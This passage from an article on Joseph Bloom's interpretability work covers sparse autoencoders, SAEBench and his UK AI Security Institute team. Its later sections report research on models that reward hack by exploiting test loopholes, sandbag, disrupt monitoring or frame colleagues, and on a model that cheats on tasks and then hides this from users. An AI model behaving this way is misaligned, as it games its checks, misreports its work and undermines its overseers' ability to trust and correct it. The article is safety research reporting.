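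They then measured absorption in real models by counting words that the probe classified correctly but the first-letter features missed. A word counted only if ablating one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect than ablating any other. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds for Gemma and some they had trained on Llama and Qwen models. Sparser SAEs and those with larger dictionaries showed more absorption. The measured rates are probably too low, since the method misses cases where several features share the absorbed role or where the general feature is only weakened. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter away from the word.

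Bloom had thought something like this was possible. When a commenter on the launch post worried that SAEs might find combinations of features that merely tend to occur together, he replied that the suspicion was reasonable given the L1 penalty, but that it was "far from obvious" how to think about it in practice. He had also co-written a study in which a second SAE, trained on the directions of the first, split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

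In a later comment, Bloom used the letter E to explain why absorption matters to people who trace circuits. They would like to find one feature that is active on every word starting with E. Instead, they find one that is active on most of those words, plus many others, such as one for "Europe", that have absorbed the rest. Each of these adds a node, so a simple diagram becomes complicated. The problem is worse for safety monitoring, because a feature that seems to track deception could be inactive in some cases and its dashboard wouldn't show it.

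Absorption may be unusually easy to find with first letters, because any feature for a single word also implies a first letter. Bloom told a reader that the team had also seen absorption with more general features, though less often. The study therefore cannot be used to predict how often a feature for deception would fail. But the calculation requires only that one concept always implies another, which is common outside spelling.

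### SAEBench

Absorption doesn't show up in the usual measures of an SAE. The merged feature reconstructs the activations perfectly and is sparser, so by those measures it is an improvement. SAEBench, which Bloom helped to build, tests SAEs in eight ways:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations |
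| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a feature and then predict where it is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can identify a known concept |
| Feature absorption | How often other features take over a first-letter feature's role |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology and leaves other knowledge intact |
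| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating a few features stops a classifier for professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating one concept's features leaves other concepts alone |

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly to compare them on Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at ordinary levels of sparsity. This design nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires the small ones to reconstruct the activations by themselves, which encourages the SAE to keep general features. It was worse at reconstruction than some other designs, so a researcher who relied on the usual measures would have passed it over. The plain ReLU SAE, the kind Bloom had released for GPT-2 Small, did worse than other designs on five measures.

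Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made individual features easier to describe, but they made absorption clearly worse in every design except Matryoshka. This was a setback for a field that had hoped to solve its problems by training bigger SAEs. The benchmark is also limited, because most of its tests need concepts with known labels, which cover a tiny part of what a model represents. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the Matryoshka design lost its advantage at removing spurious correlations, perhaps because small models represent the relevant concepts weakly.

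Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledged that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, which they kept to cover a wide range of uses. In 2025, the fact that simpler methods could beat SAEs became the main argument against them.

### "What if SAEs suck?"

The team had addressed this question in the launch post's FAQ. They were "cautiously optimistic" about SAEs but said the science was far from settled. If SAEs turned out to be bad, they hoped Neuronpedia would help people "work that out ASAP", and they suggested comparing SAEs with other techniques and deliberately looking for their failures.

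Researchers at Stanford compared methods for steering a model towards a concept and for detecting the concept in text in *AxBench* (2025). To steer with an SAE, a researcher adds a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any other steering method tested. For detection, a good method was to use the difference between the average activations with and without the concept as a direction. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

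In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Nanda leads, reported its own negative results on SAEs. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. Linear probes on ordinary activations did better than probes on SAE features, and the team decided to give SAE research lower priority. This carried particular weight because the same team had made Gemma Scope and Nanda had supervised Bloom's work on SAEs.

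To steer with an SAE, a researcher must first choose a feature, and AxBench relied on labels from Neuronpedia to do this. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) selected labels by another method and found that SAEs then steered about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that AxBench had used as a baseline. The AxBench result was therefore partly a failure to find the right features. Neuronpedia's older labels were based on the texts on which a feature is active, which may not show how the feature affects the model's output. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced labels that are also based on the next tokens a feature promotes. Matching LoRA is still a modest success, because prompting is easier and worked better in AxBench.

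The more important reply is that these comparisons favour methods that require researchers to know the concept in advance. A probe for harmful intent needs labelled examples of it, while SAEs need no labels, which was Bloom's original reason for using them. Anthropic still uses SAEs to examine its models, but the output is unwieldy. According to a June 2026 note in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety. Anthropic's researchers have tried averaging activations over a whole turn of conversation to reduce the number.

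Evidence from 2025 supports a narrower use of SAEs than many people hoped in 2024. Researchers should try a prompt or a probe first when they can already name and label the concept they are looking for. SAEs make more sense for exploration, provided that researchers test the results with another method. Bloom's 2024 answer holds up fairly well, since he helped to find one of the technique's main faults and to build a benchmark that exposed others.

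### The tools after Bloom

Lin made Neuronpedia open source in March 2025, after pausing most new functions for two months to prepare the code. Every collaboration had previously depended on his own engineering time, but researchers could now add their methods themselves or run a private copy. He also released more than four terabytes of data, covering 11 models and over 50 million explanations of features and other directions. By then, the site had also added AxBench and let users search its concepts, which AxBench offers as an alternative to SAE features.

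The first collaboration with Anthropic, in June 2025, let visitors generate attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another as a model produces its answer. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced another Anthropic demonstration in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. It shows when a chatbot drifts from its usual character and limits the drift. They were also uploading Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, which has more than 64 million features across ten models. DeepMind's interpretability team had continued to produce SAEs for others to use, even after making them a lower priority in its own research.

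Chanin now develops SAELens, which has reached version 6 and supports Matryoshka SAEs and other newer designs. In 2026 he trained SAEs for recent open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

Neuronpedia no longer depends on SAEs. It offers a tool that translates activations into plain English and another, the Jacobian lens, that shows which concepts a model represents at each token. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site added 8.6 million ordinary neurons in November 2026, with 1.3 million explanations from the research community. Lin had originally built the site for neurons in 2023, before Bloom persuaded him to focus on researchers.

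## Leading white-box research at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government established the institute in November 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its researchers test new models, often before release, and share their findings with policymakers and AI companies. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes it as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. The institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on *Why I joined AISI*, an essay by Geoffrey Irving, who was then its chief scientist.

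Bloom's profiles do not give his start date. His forum page lists a January 2025 post with Irving and a 10 July 2025 update from the institute's White Box Control team, so he had joined by July and may already have been there in January.

When the UK AI Security Institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised for someone to lead a new Mechanistic Interpretability team, probably the one Bloom took over. According to the advert, UK AISI's *Interpretability Researcher*, the team would work on a single question, "how can we tell if a model is scheming?", using methods that included training SAEs and finding circuits. In an earlier version of his profile, Bloom called his group the White Box Evaluations Team and described it as mainly an interpretability team concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not.

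The group is now called Model Transparency. It still works on scheming, but Bloom also lists auditing and monitorability, meaning how well an observer can tell what a model is doing. Interpretability is now only one of the group's methods, and in a later advert for the team, UK AISI listed interpretability experience as useful but not essential.

### What white-box access adds

A black-box test uses only a model's outputs. If the model can lie convincingly, or recognises that it is being tested, good answers are weak evidence that it is safe. White-box methods also use its weights or activations. UK AISI's *Interpretability*, a list of research questions, describes using these methods to look for properties that the outputs do not reveal, such as deception or an undisclosed ability, and to change the activations directly to see how the behaviour changes.

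A linear probe, for example, might detect a lie that looks true from the text alone. But it is hard to know what a probe has learned to detect. A probe meant to find an intention to deceive might respond to false statements in general, or to the model's estimate of what the user believes. Questioning the model lets the researcher choose exactly which claim to test. The institute therefore suggests combining probes with questioning. In its research agenda, it calls comparing white-box and black-box methods essential, since each may have advantages in different situations.

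In December 2025, UK AISI published the team's paper on an auditing game that evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests.

### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

The team's study of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave worse more generally, began with a result from Anthropic. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learned to reward hack in the company's own training environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Reward hacking means earning a training reward without doing the intended task, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

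Outside researchers did not have Claude's weights or the details of its training, so they could not tell whether the result held for other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They wanted a "model organism", a misaligned model that researchers can study in place of a dangerous future one.

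They used four models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. They trained each one on competitive programming problems in an environment with three deliberate loopholes, such as being able to end a program before the tests could fail it. They removed easy problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 5% on the rest. Passing the tests counted four times as much towards the reward as setting out the reasoning in the required format.

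The models learned about the loopholes in two ways. In the prompt runs, the team described the loopholes in the instructions but told the model not to use them. In the document runs, the team first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described the loopholes, and then left them out of the instructions. For comparison, the team ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

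To measure misalignment, the team began with Anthropic's six evaluations. The original grading had counted some confused or evasive answers as misaligned, so the team replaced it with a stricter grader that looked for clear ill intent. They also dropped two evaluations that did not suit open models. Of the remaining four, two produced most of the effect: Monitor Disruption, about interfering with monitoring, and Frame Colleague, about incriminating a co-worker. These are results from some of the runs with the most misalignment:

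| Run | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, Olmo 7B | 2% | 18% | 4.3% |
| Prompt, Olmo 32B | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| Prompt, GPT-OSS 20B | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, first run | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, second run | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, first run | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

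None of these runs exceeded 7.5% on the other two evaluations. The overall scores equal the sum of the four rates divided by six, so the average seems to count the dropped evaluations as zeros. Dividing by four would raise every score by half, making the highest in the table about 19%, but would not change the ranking of the runs.

Reward hacking reproduced well. All four models learned it in the prompt runs under most training settings. In the document runs, both Olmo models learned it, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The wider misalignment was much less consistent. In the document runs, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. Olmo 7B had the highest score, but its comparison model had drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the increase was less certain. GPT-OSS 120B barely changed in the prompt runs.

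The document training also made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found. Reward hacking therefore cannot explain all the misalignment in the document runs. A configuration mistake produced a third set of runs that used both the documents and the prompt. In these runs, all the models learned to hack, and the two Olmo models gave some of the study's most extreme answers, but GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned.

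Anthropic had also reported that telling a model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment. The team tried this on Olmo 7B and got no clear result. When a reader pointed out that a prompt asking the model to hack seemed to have made the misalignment worse, the team replied that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

Golechha and colleagues suggested several reasons for the weaker effect. Three loopholes are easy to memorise, so the models may have learned those tricks rather than a general habit of seeking reward. The effect might be stronger in larger models. Open models might also not regard hacking as wrong, or might have too weak a sense of self to go from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model".

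*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a later paper by other researchers (June 2026), counts against the first two explanations. Its experiment used a diverse set of environments and included Kimi K2.5, a much larger model than any the team had trained. The models' hacking generalised to new kinds of environment, but they showed essentially no undesired behaviour on tests of character. The experiment did not use synthetic documents, so it does not show whether such documents strengthen the effect.

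The study's most original finding was that models trained with a higher KL penalty more often cheated while describing an honest attempt at the problem in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The KL penalty, used in some runs, discourages a model from drifting too far from its original version during training. The team had compared only a few runs and did not claim that the penalty was the cause, but they published a follow-up in June.

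One reader tested this finding by deleting the reasoning from a released model's answers. The model still cheated in all 20 samples, which suggests that the reasoning was not driving the cheating. Another reader objected that the training charts counted hacking-related words, so a model that mentioned a loophole only to reject it would count as considering it. Golechha and colleagues agreed that the word count could be wrong and said they had also used language models to check the reasoning in the important runs.

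The study measured the models' behaviour but did not examine their internals. A reader suggested finding the direction that represents a model's idea of itself, then removing or strengthening it to test the "sense of self" explanation. The team released some of the trained models and the training data, so outside researchers can run this test. The team also planned its own study of what causes emergent misalignment in open models. Claude Opus 4.6 ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the code.

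### Questions for outside researchers

In August 2025 Bloom posted the four groups of interpretability questions from UK AISI's Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for research on alignment and AI control.

One of the institute's questions on lie detection is whether there is a universal mechanism for lying that a model must use to deceive anyone. If there is, a detector built on today's models might work on later ones. The institute also asks whether several detectors together do better than a single probe.

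The section on future models returns to topics from Bloom's earlier work. It includes the question of how to train SAEs at a fraction of the cost, and cites feature absorption as a known problem. It also proposes testing features and circuits on superhuman chess programs or models trained on biological data, which may use concepts that people do not have.

The third set of questions is about changing a model's activations to alter its behaviour. UK AISI wrote that no method for doing this had yet proved reliable. Researchers might use such a method to change a model's beliefs, and so reveal behaviour that is hard to produce with a prompt, or to make the model less aware that it is being tested. In April 2026 Bloom and colleagues published an attempt to reproduce this kind of steering in a large open model.

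The last heading, "eliciting bad contexts", was also the subject of his January 2025 post with Irving. The problem is to use a model's internals to identify situations that would make it behave maliciously, without waiting for them to occur. Developers could then include those situations in training.

*ContextBench* (2025), by Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, including Bloom, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It introduces a benchmark for methods that modify text so that it activates a chosen feature inside a model or produces a chosen behaviour. Unlike feature dashboards, which only collect existing texts, these methods produce new ones. In one task, which uses 205 SAE features from Gemma and Llama models, the text has to activate a feature strongly while remaining fluent. The features vary in how often they are active and in whether they respond to a few words or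 a whole paragraph.

### Testing GPT-5.6 Sol

In a May 2026 report that drew on 25 expert interviews, the team concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode, although developers can act now to preserve them. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises the report. Two months later, OpenAI published results from the institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. In *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, Bloom wrote that Model Transparency had tested the model before deployment, and he referred readers to the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

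OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) credits the institute without naming the team, but has a section on monitorability, the team's field. The main finding was that the model was easier to monitor through its reasoning than through its actions and messages alone. The institute gave the model machine learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores, which created an incentive to cheat. In its reasoning, the model often described its strategies as cheating, but it then played them down or omitted them in its message to the user. It also showed signs of anticipating how it might be monitored.

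Another test measured whether the model could take an unwanted action unnoticed while doing a legitimate task. Monitors that read its reasoning were much more reliable than those that saw only its actions, and the original reasoning was more useful than a summary. The institute also asked the model to shape its reasoning in specified ways. It could do so to some extent, but the institute found no evidence that this made monitoring its reasoning ineffective. In OpenAI's version of this test, the model succeeded in 1.3% of cases where the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

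The institute also tested the model on maths problems without written reasoning, because monitors cannot read unwritten reasoning. The model had a time horizon of 3.6 minutes on these problems, up from 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. This was below the trend for the best public models, which the institute considered good news for safety.

OpenAI's own tests also found that monitors did much better with access to the reasoning, which supports the institute's main result. But the card does not give detection rates for the institute's monitors, so readers cannot judge how much the reasoning helped them. Comparisons with GPT-5.5 also need care, because the institute had the full reasoning only for the newer model. The card does not describe any tests in which the institute used the model's activations. Chain-of-thought monitoring requires more access than most users have, but it still relies on text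 the model writes.

### The case for working in government

In May 2026, a reader asked Bloom to justify a job advert for his team, and he replied with an argument for working at the institute. He said that the reply was quick and represented only his personal views.

He saw a role for the institute whether or not governments become willing to act on AI. If they do, which he thought less likely, they will need to know which norms are good and how to regulate well, and the UK could be influential. If they do not, the institute can make it easier for companies to do the right thing, and can put pressure on them by showing that a safeguard may not work or that a safety argument has a flaw.

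There is some evidence for both. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave in 2026, Irving recalled helping to word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety pledges by AI companies, and said he had seen many cases where technical research informed policy. He added that much of this happened behind the scenes, so outsiders have to take his word for it. As for pressure on companies, the GPT-5.6 card shows that OpenAI will publish unflattering findings from the institute, but not that it changed the model because of them.

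Access is a harder problem, particularly for a team that studies models' internals. Irving wrote that research is easiest inside AI companies if it needs full white-box access to the most advanced models or very large training runs. In the emergent misalignment study, the team could not see Anthropic's training process and could not easily train models much larger than 120 billion parameters. But Irving argued that research needing such access or scale is only part of what matters. He had once thought that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside companies, and now called that "a bad take". In his view, companies tend to pursue a narrow range of safety strategies, and independent groups may find ones that work. The study partly supports him, because Anthropic's result needed an outside check and open models were enough to show that it did not fully carry over.

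Bloom also argued that the institute has good incentives. It is not an AI company, and its staff cannot have significant conflicts of interest. Many senior staff could work at a leading laboratory and have chosen not to, so he saw no strong drive to impress the companies. He conceded that junior staff might feel one. He thought the pressures to overstate and understate risks roughly cancelled out.

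Bloom's argument about incentives answers a worry about personal motives and gives good reason to trust what the institute publishes, but the institute still depends on companies for access to unreleased models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that tested the same OpenAI model, worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing. The system card does not describe the institute's own terms. METR also warned that if future models appear better behaved, a standard pre-deployment test cannot establish whether they have improved or learned to evade detection, because telling the difference requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

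His remaining argument was about research habits: he said the team records its beliefs in advance, separates observations from conclusions and asks others to attack its results. The institute has asked the same of others. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which the institute criticised many tests for scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. The emergent misalignment study mostly met that standard. It had a proper comparison group, kept its explanations separate from its results and reported where it had failed to reproduce Anthropic's findings. The team did not publish any predictions it had recorded beforehand with the study, so readers cannot check which results surprised it.
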